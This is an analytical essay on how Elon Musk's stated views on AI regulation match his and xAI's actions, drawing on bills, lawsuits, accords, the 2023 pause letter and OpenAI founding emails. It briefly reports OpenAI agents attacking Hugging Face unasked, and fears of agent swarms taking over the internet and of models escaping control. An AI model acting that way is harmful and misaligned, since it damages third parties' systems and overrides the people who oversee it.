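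Musk was more specific about weapons. In 2015 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Two years later he and more than a hundred other founders of robotics and AI companies asked the United Nations to protect people from such weapons, and in 2018 he signed a pledge not to help develop or trade lethal autonomous weapons. All three documents concern a specific product, and the first proposes a clear rule. But they deal mainly with how armies might use machines that follow orders, and signing them required little sacrifice from Musk because neither Tesla nor SpaceX sold such weapons.

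### The referee

Musk had already signed the pause letter and announced xAI when he attended a closed Senate forum on AI on September 13, 2023, with Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and others. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. He said that "every single person" raised a hand, according to Fortune (2023). Musk recalled that almost everyone did.

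Afterwards Musk told reporters that AI needed a "referee", as sports do. Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023) reported, citing CNBC, that he called for a federal department of AI. Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'* reported milder remarks, in which he predicted that an independent agency, like those that regulate aviation and broadcasting, was "likely at some point" and said that Congress was not yet ready to regulate AI well.

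He also described how the rules should come about, but set no deadline. A group would study the situation and propose rules, the industry would object, and after some kind of consensus the rules would become law. This is close to the slow process he had complained about in 2017, except that it starts before a disaster.

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, Musk told reporters he wanted an independent third-party referee that could observe the leading AI companies and "at least sound the alarm" if it had concerns, though it could not penalize them, James reported for Reuters. He said that insight had to come before oversight, and worried that governments would "jump the gun" and make rules without knowing enough, according to Villegas (2023), in *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'*.

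Musk may have been describing what a two-day summit could achieve, not all that he wanted. The next day, in a conversation transcribed by Skeptic, he told Rishi Sunak that regulation "will be annoying" but that government should act as a referee for public safety. Still, the officials he asked for in these 2023 remarks would be able to watch, not to stop everyone as he had wanted in 2017, before he had an AI company of his own. The change is suspicious, but he had not given up on compulsion altogether, since the pause letter he signed in March 2023 said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves.

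### Musk and xAI on particular rules

| Date | Rule | Position | Would it have bound xAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047, on the safety of very large models | Musk supported it | Almost certainly, but the governor vetoed it |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | xAI signed only the safety chapter | The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is not |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53, on frontier safety plans and incidents | Unclear | Yes |
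| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, on similar matters | Unclear | Yes |
| December 2025 | California's AB 2013, on training data | xAI sued to block it | Yes |
| April 2026 | Colorado's SB 24-205, on algorithmic discrimination | xAI sued to block it | Yes, according to xAI's own complaint |
| May 2026 | US government testing before release | xAI agreed to it | Only by its own agreement |
| May 2026 | US executive order on powerful models, shelved | Disputed | No; testing was voluntary |
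| September 2026 | White House accord | Musk signed it | Not legally |

The dates for SB 53 and the RAISE Act are when the governors signed them, and the dates for the lawsuits are when xAI filed them.

### SB 1047

Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best evidence that he meant his calls for regulation. The bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to Quartz, developers would have had to test these models for safety, put safeguards in place and be able to shut them down immediately, and the state attorney general could have taken action over severe harm. Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, and Yann LeCun opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton supported it.

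On August 26, 2024, with a vote approaching, Musk posted that this was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California should "probably" pass the bill (Fortune, 2024). He added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. That would mean he started by 2004, ten years before his first well-known call for it.

xAI was then preparing to train much larger models, and Grok 3, which it released the following February, would almost certainly have been expensive enough to count. A cynic could say that Musk hoped to burden OpenAI, which opposed the bill. But the cost of testing and paperwork tends to weigh more on a small company than on a large one, and in 2024 xAI was the smaller of the two. Musk was also asking for a rule with legal force, from a state where he did business, at a time when much of the industry was fighting it.

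However, this support required little of Musk. He wrote a post, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so xAI never had to comply. It is therefore unclear whether Musk would have been as willing to follow the law as he was to endorse it.

California later passed SB 53, and New York passed the RAISE Act. Both laws rely more on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. It is unclear whether Musk or xAI supported or opposed either law.

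### One chapter of the European code

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. To help them comply, the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models.

xAI signed only the third. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI appears separately, and Meta does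 not appear at all.

xAI could have refused the whole code, so signing the safety chapter is some evidence that it was not only trying to avoid work. But the concession was limited, because the Act's safety duties apply to the most advanced models whether or not the developer signs. Although xAI rejected the transparency and copyright chapters, the Commission notes that the company must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements in those areas.

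### The state lawsuits

xAI's objection to disclosure reached an American court that December. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they train on. An illustrator might learn from it which datasets went into Grok and when xAI collected them, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains.

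xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were valuable precisely because competitors could not see them, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It brought claims under three amendments to the US Constitution, IAPP reported, including the First, which protects speech and sometimes protects people from having to speak.

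In early March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. He found that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry did not show that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed and argued its case on November 18. The appeals court had not published a decision by November 28. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, sided with California. Its brief, summarized in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that require accurate information about a commercial product, and that this law does not seem to burden xAI's speech unduly.

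On April 9, 2026, xAI filed a suit challenging a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", or unfair treatment by software that helps decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The law was due to take effect on June 30. xAI said the law would force Grok to give answers that matched the state's opinions on diversity and fairness. It wrote in its complaint, quoted in ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*, that the law would "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems. xAI also argued that the law was too vague and reached beyond Colorado's borders.

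Two weeks later the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It made a different argument, based on equal protection, objecting that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affect groups such as races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

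The court did not decide who was right. Both sides and the Justice Department asked for a pause because legislators might replace the law before it took effect. A magistrate judge agreed and shielded companies from penalties for violations up to two weeks after any decision on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

Neither suit conflicts with Musk's warnings about extinction, because neither a training data summary nor a fair lending rule would restrain a superintelligence. The California suit is harder to reconcile with his insistence that insight should come before oversight, since xAI sued to avoid giving the public a fairly modest amount of information. Musk could reply that a regulator can inspect a company in confidence, whereas a published summary also informs its rivals. That distinction is reasonable, and in May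 2026 xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate its models before release, as did Google and Microsoft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

### The executive order that Trump did not sign

A little over two weeks later, several news organizations reported that Musk had helped stop a federal plan for very similar testing. The plan was an executive order that President Trump was due to sign on May 21, 2026. It was largely a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company had restricted access to it.

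The order would have let developers give national security agencies their most powerful models for testing up to 90 days before release. It would also have set up a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats to banks, hospitals and other essential services. Participation would have been voluntary, and the draft said that it created no mandatory licence. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the order, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

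Trump called off the signing while executives were on their way to the ceremony. He said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. News reports agree that the investor David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March and still had influence with him, had objected. Sacks feared that the voluntary tests would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later government could make them compulsory.

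Reports differed on Musk's part in Trump's decision not to sign the AI executive order. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg convinced Trump not to sign, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP story in Gulf News. Semafor also reported that the three men persuaded the White House, and that Musk and others had won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but it did not report what Musk said, and it cited a source who gave Trump's own hatred of regulation as the main reason.

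Musk wrote on X that the claim was false. He said he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

Musk's denial is compatible with Axios's timing if Trump had made up his mind before they talked, on Wednesday night or early on Thursday. It contradicts the other two accounts, but those rest on anonymous sources, and officials who had spent weeks negotiating the order may have preferred to blame billionaires. Agreement among several outlets is weaker confirmation than it looks because they may have spoken to the same few people, and Kahn relied partly on other press accounts. Musk also had an obvious reason to deny that he had blocked a safety measure. Without a record of the calls, outsiders cannot settle the matter, and the episode should carry little weight in judging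 him.

Musk denied knowing what was in the order, although Axios had published details of it that week and the White House had briefed leading AI companies on it. If his denial was true, he had paid little attention when the government came close to creating a weak version of the federal oversight he had wanted for years.

Trump signed a narrower order on June 2 that asked for access 30 days before release instead of 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). It also told several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack and to decide which models count as "covered". Sacks secured the shorter window and helped obtain a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) shows that a coalition of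 advocates was still asking Trump that September to publish the framework for these reviews.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The short document describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should:

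1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and make sure that they do not hack other systems;
2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports.

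The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards, similar to the regular calls Musk had proposed in July. The accord mentions that laws may eventually make sense but creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

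The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when administration officials met the six signatories. The companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

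The outside auditor is fairly similar to the referee Musk described at Bletchley, who watches and raises the alarm, but the company chooses the auditor. The board committee is a weaker check at SpaceX than it might be elsewhere because Musk controls the election of the directors who would sit on it.

### Is there a principle behind the pattern?

A preference for a single federal rule over differing state laws would explain both lawsuits and Musk's talk of a federal agency, but not his support for SB 1047, a state bill. Such a preference is reasonable, since fifty different sets of rules would be hard to follow. He might have come to prefer federal rules after 2024, but xAI's main complaints in court, about trade secrets and compelled speech, would apply equally to a federal law with the same contents.

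A better explanation is that Musk accepts rules about catastrophic danger and resists rules about a model's answers or training data. That fits SB 1047, the split decision on the European code, both lawsuits, the testing agreement and the accord. It also fits his stated fears. Musk believes that training AI to give false answers is itself dangerous, so if he thinks Colorado's law would make Grok repeat the state's opinions, he can oppose it as a threat to safety. The principle is rather convenient for him, because he can turn almost any dispute about Grok's answers into a dispute about safety. The clearest exception to this pattern would be the shelved executive order, if he did help to stop it.

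Musk may instead prefer voluntary rules to binding ones, a less flattering explanation that fits his record nearly as well as a preference for safety rules over other rules. Apart from SB 1047, the safety measures he or xAI endorsed from 2024 on were voluntary, while both rules xAI fought in court were compulsory. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because SB 1047 is the only compulsory safety rule on which his view is clear. His support for that bill suggests that he does prefer safety rules, but he expressed it in a single post, two years before the accord.

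Musk argued in 2017 that competition forces companies to race and that only a regulator with power over all of them can make them stop. That argument is the best reason to want more than voluntary promises. A company that has signed a voluntary accord still has competitors and impatient shareholders, and can drop its promises when they become expensive. In September 2026 Musk also backed a call to slow frontier development, but the accord he signed that month gives no one the power to make a company wait.

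## Calls to slow AI development in 2023 and 2026

Musk has twice publicly backed slowing the development of the most advanced AI. In March 2023, while he was setting up a company to build such AI, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in its development. In September 2026, when he owned one of the leading developers, he agreed with Dario Amodei's proposal to slow its development.

### What the pause letter asked

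The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

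The letter called for a pause on only some AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors", and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Musk, whom The Decoder listed among the business leaders who signed, therefore endorsed a text he had not written, though he had funded the organization that produced it.

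### From Nevada to the launch

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | The Information reports that Musk has approached researchers about a laboratory to rival OpenAI |
| March 9 | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada, with himself as the only listed director |
| March 22 | Date on the pause letter |
| March 29 | The letter is public, with Musk's name on it |
| April 11 | Business Insider reports that Musk has bought about 10,000 graphics processors for an AI project at Twitter and hired two researchers from DeepMind |
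| April 14 | The Wall Street Journal reports the Nevada filing |
| April 17 | Musk tells Tucker Carlson that he will build "TruthGPT", a rival to ChatGPT |
| July 12 | Musk announces xAI |

The institute's page dates the letter March 22, while Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says that the signatories co-signed it on March 29. Musk had incorporated his company before either date. Incorporation alone is weak evidence that he was serious, since anyone can register a company in Nevada in a day and never use it. The processors and the recruits are better evidence. News of both came out after the letter, but he may well have ordered the processors and begun recruiting before he signed.

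None of this broke the letter's terms, which restricted very large training runs and did not mention founding a laboratory. But it fit less well with the letter's purpose, because the letter called on developers to step back from a "dangerous race" and Musk was about to add another competitor.

A more serious complaint is that Musk did not disclose his plans. The letter identified him as the chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Someone who read it in March could have taken him for a worried outsider, or at most for a man whose cars used AI, when he was already preparing to compete with the companies he was asking to stop. People who follow the industry closely could have known of his interest in a new laboratory from The Information's story, but most readers of the letter would not have seen it. A sentence about his plans would have let them judge his signature properly.

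### Whether xAI could have broken the pause

If every laboratory had agreed, the pause would have lasted until at least late September 2023. xAI, which had almost no staff at the start, would have broken it only by starting to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 within six months.

The processors alone did not quite rule this out. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An A100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI used for the job, manages roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. With 10,000 of them, the time needed to match GPT-4 is

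2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 1.2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ seconds,

or a little over 190 days, slightly longer than the pause. Nvidia's newer H100 was two or three times as fast and would have cut this to two or three months. But first Musk's team would have had to install the chips, collect the data and write the training software, and most of the team did not exist in March.

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023 after about two months of training, and ranked it below GPT-4 in the announcement. The company did not clearly match GPT-4 until it released Grok-2 in August 2024, 17 months after the letter. A pause would have had to last nearly three times the letter's six-month minimum before it held xAI back.

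The pause proposed in the letter would therefore have applied to work that OpenAI could already do but Musk could not. His signature could still have been sincere, but it did not show that he feared AI enough to give something up. Whether a delay would have helped him catch up is a separate question about his commercial interests.

### Signing without expecting a pause

Musk later said that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause, and that he signed to be on record as recommending one. The letter said that laboratories should pause, and a person can believe that while being sure that they won't, just as people can sincerely vote for a candidate who is certain to lose. His statement is therefore not the confession of insincerity that critics have taken it to be.

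His signature would be insincere only if he did not want the pause. Around the time of xAI's launch that July, he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. This supports his account, although by then he also needed to explain the new company.

However, his explanation makes the signature weaker evidence that he was willing to observe a pause. He may have been sincere, but if he was sure that no pause would happen, he signed without expecting to have to observe one.

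Musk's signature also doesn't show what he would have done if the other developers had agreed to pause. A developer who most wanted everyone to pause, but thought it pointless to pause alone, would sign the letter and keep building until the others stopped. Someone who most wanted his rivals to pause while he continued would sign it too. The institute's FAQs argued that the leaders of the big laboratories probably wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Musk's own preference would have become clear only from how he acted after his competitors agreed.

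### Two statements without his name

Musk did not sign the best-known statement on AI extinction risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Reuters that he had invited Musk and hoped he would sign that week, but Musk's name never appeared. His absence means very little, because he had given similar warnings since 2014, often in stronger words, and six weeks after the statement his new company, xAI, named Hendrycks as an adviser.

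The October 2025 statement on superintelligence was much more demanding. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, which also organized this statement, counts more than 134,000 signatures. Musk did not sign it at launch and does not appear to have signed it since. Altman and Amodei did not sign it either.

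Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, which would not have constrained him at the time, but did not sign the call for a ban with no end date, which would have outlawed what he was trying to build. This is only weak evidence that his warnings are insincere, because a ban is a far bigger request than a pause, and many people who sincerely fear superintelligence think a ban would fail or would give the lead to the least scrupulous government. But his signature on the pause letter is not evidence that he favours stopping development.

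### Amodei's plan and Musk's three words

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and might advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. OpenAI's agents had also, without being asked, attacked the start-up Hugging Face in a hack that OpenAI disclosed in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

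His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
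3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Without that step, outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

Musk replied on X that "Dario is right" (Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, called giving evaluators employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

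The difference matters because people could check whether Altman kept his word. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed their quality but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Musk's post can't be checked in the same way, because he might have been agreeing with the diagnosis, all three steps or only the general sentiment. The newsletter writer Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained that Musk gave up nothing by posting the three words. That is true, although a short post can still commit someone if he follows it up.

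Musk's agreement was still notable because it came so soon after his remark to The Economist about not pressing a stop button, although Amodei was proposing a slowdown, not a stop. The Hugging Face attack came to light after that interview and may have changed Musk's mind, but he does not seem to have said so.

Amodei disagrees with Musk about 2023. He writes that nobody could have used a pause well then, because the models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. Studying them for signs of danger, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for laboratory research, but a weaker one to the rest of the letter, which also wanted the time for auditing rules and new regulators. Governments can begin work on those before dangerous models exist, and Musk told the state governors in 2017 that they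 have to.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that President Trump dismissed the September plan two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Grech wrote that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the plan by September 17. Twelve days later, Musk signed Trump's accord, which sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

### What xAI did next

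Nine days after Musk's post, xAI released Grok 4.7, its most capable model so far. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the model had a new base model (the version produced by the first phase of training), and that xAI had given it harder tasks than its predecessor and more time to work on them.

The release of Grok 4.7 does not amount to a broken promise. A company finishes most of the work on a model well before releasing it, so Grok 4.7 reflects xAI's work over the summer. The model beat one of Anthropic's models on a chip design test and on legal work, but it trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design, so it was not a large advance over the best existing models. xAI also added safeguards that, by its account, set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests about biology and hacking. These safeguards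 help against people who misuse Grok, but they do much less about Amodei's other worry, that a model might do harm nobody asked for.

xAI's training plans are more informative than one release. In June, Musk had said that it would release a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, as IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported. In April he had said that the company was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Grok 4.5 was built on a base of 1.5 trillion.

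He does not appear to have withdrawn or scaled back either plan after September 12. On November 10 he conceded that Grok 4.8, then still in testing, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. But he thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). His company could have caught up without moving the frontier, but Musk was predicting that it would pass a leading model, two months after he had agreed that the leaders were moving too fast.

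Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still unreleased in early December. The delay seems to be due to engineering problems rather than a deliberate slowdown. 新智元 reports that the team spent six to eight months rewriting its training software from scratch, which Musk expects to benefit the new models. An engineering delay also gives safety researchers more time, but unintentionally. If xAI had wanted credit for restraint, it would presumably have presented the delay as deliberate.

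xAI has also not announced any evaluators with employee-like access. Its promise under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor by December 31 is the nearest thing to a change, and it might grow into something similar. Three months is not long, and OpenAI needed two of them to arrange a partial version. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both had outsiders at work or under contract by the end of November.

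### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. They also point to a July statement by employees of several laboratories, who described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

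The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to hold back together instead of competing. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies decide how safe it is through private deals. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

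If competitors could lawfully agree to hold back any product they called dangerous, some would claim danger for profit. Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between laboratories, or at least enable them. The claim against Musk looks weak, though, because American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and "Dario is right" is an opinion, not a promise to act. The less xAI changed after September 12, the more easily Musk can deny that he agreed to slow down, though that also makes it harder for others to believe he meant to.

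xAI did not immediately comment on the suit, and Musk does not seem to have responded to it since. He has been equally quiet about the more detailed proposals that followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may be used to build better AI. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

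Lawyers usually tell defendants not to discuss the subject of a lawsuit, so Musk's silence is weak evidence that he has lost interest. But the suit also names Anthropic and OpenAI, and their leaders kept making proposals.

The first step of Amodei's plan is to let evaluators in, which a company can do without waiting for its competitors. Even the people suing xAI accept that it is allowed to act alone. Musk could say in 2023 that nobody else would pause, and he can say in 2026 that a joint slowdown might be illegal, but neither reason applies to this step.

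## Emails and sworn testimony about who should control AI

Musk publicly proposed to prevent an AI dictatorship by spreading AI so widely that nobody could monopolize it, but he privately negotiated over how much of OpenAI he would control. His 2024 lawsuit against the company made public many of the founders' emails, texts and notes. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, puts them in order.

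### The founding exchange

Altman wrote to Musk on May 25, 2015, that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", backed by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. Musk answered two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

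This is the argument for entering the AI race, and Altman made it to Musk eight years before Musk founded xAI. The date also counts against Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a speciesist. If Tegmark is right that Musk and Page quarrelled on July 18, 2015, Altman had proposed the laboratory more than seven weeks earlier.

Altman sent a fuller plan in June. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and when it was unclear what that required, five people would decide. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He also wanted to delay a letter on AI regulation until the laboratory had started. Musk replied, "Agree on all". So Musk was willing at the start to share power with four other people, though this was far more concentrated than giving AI to everybody.

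The following January, someone sent Musk Scott Alexander's essay against open AI and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his partners. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that in the meantime sharing their research helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. OpenAI (2024) cited this exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* as proof that he never expected the company to give AGI away. A one-word reply is little evidence of a considered opinion, but it weakens his later complaint that OpenAI stopped sharing its technology.

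Musk's fear of Google's DeepMind is much better documented. In February 2016 Brockman asked him how much to offer recruits. Musk told him to offer more, and added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

I think this email is some of the best evidence that Musk was sincerely afraid. He was writing after midnight to a colleague who already agreed with him, and he concluded that OpenAI should pay whatever it took, which was likely to cost him money. But he was afraid of a particular competitor winning, and did not say in this email that an AI might escape the control of whoever built it, even if that was OpenAI.

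### What Musk asked for in 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders thought that AGI would need far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever estimated that the hardware would eventually cost up to $10 billion. Brockman reported on July 13 that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might not be now. A week later, after reading about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Musk wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. On August 11 an OpenAI program beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

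The founders then had to decide who would run the new company. On August 28, Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI and is now the mother of four of his children, sent him questions from Brockman and Sutskever. Their only fixed condition was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Zilis thought they would accept near-total control by Musk for the first two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start a company, but the talks continued.

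Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own most of the shares. A second-hand report in a text message of September 4 said he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes the message to Zilis, while the LessWrong compilation attributes it to Brockman.

In an email of September 13, Musk described a board on which he would have the right to appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four directors would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they invited opposed them, "we should probably lose".

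Musk also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, a new director would need six votes, so any two directors could refuse. Musk's four could therefore have kept the board at seven, where they outnumbered the other founders by 4 to 3, and his control would have been temporary only if he had chosen to let it lapse. The rule would have restrained him too, since he could not have added allies or removed the founders without their help.

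### Sutskever's objection

On September 20 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. The two wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had convinced them absolute control was very important to him. They said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he also told them he hated being one.

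They expected that as the company got closer to AGI, Musk would decide to keep control, even if he didn't intend to at the time. Musk had evidently argued that their freedom to leave protected them, but they answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so a resignation would change little. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. They shared that worry, and said it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could design one that ruled this out.

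This argument is strong because it holds even if Musk meant well. Good intentions in 2017 are a poor guarantee of what he will do years later with a power nobody has ever held. Musk had told Altman in 2016 that a trustworthy owner does not make concentrated control of AI safe.

Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of valuable shares had kept them from raising the question of control sooner. They were also uneasy about Altman, and asked him why the CEO title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

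Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He told them they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would not fund it until they committed to staying. He did not mention dictatorship. In his favour, he did not try to force his terms on them, and wrote within the hour that the earlier proposal was "no longer on the table".

### Two readings of the same notes

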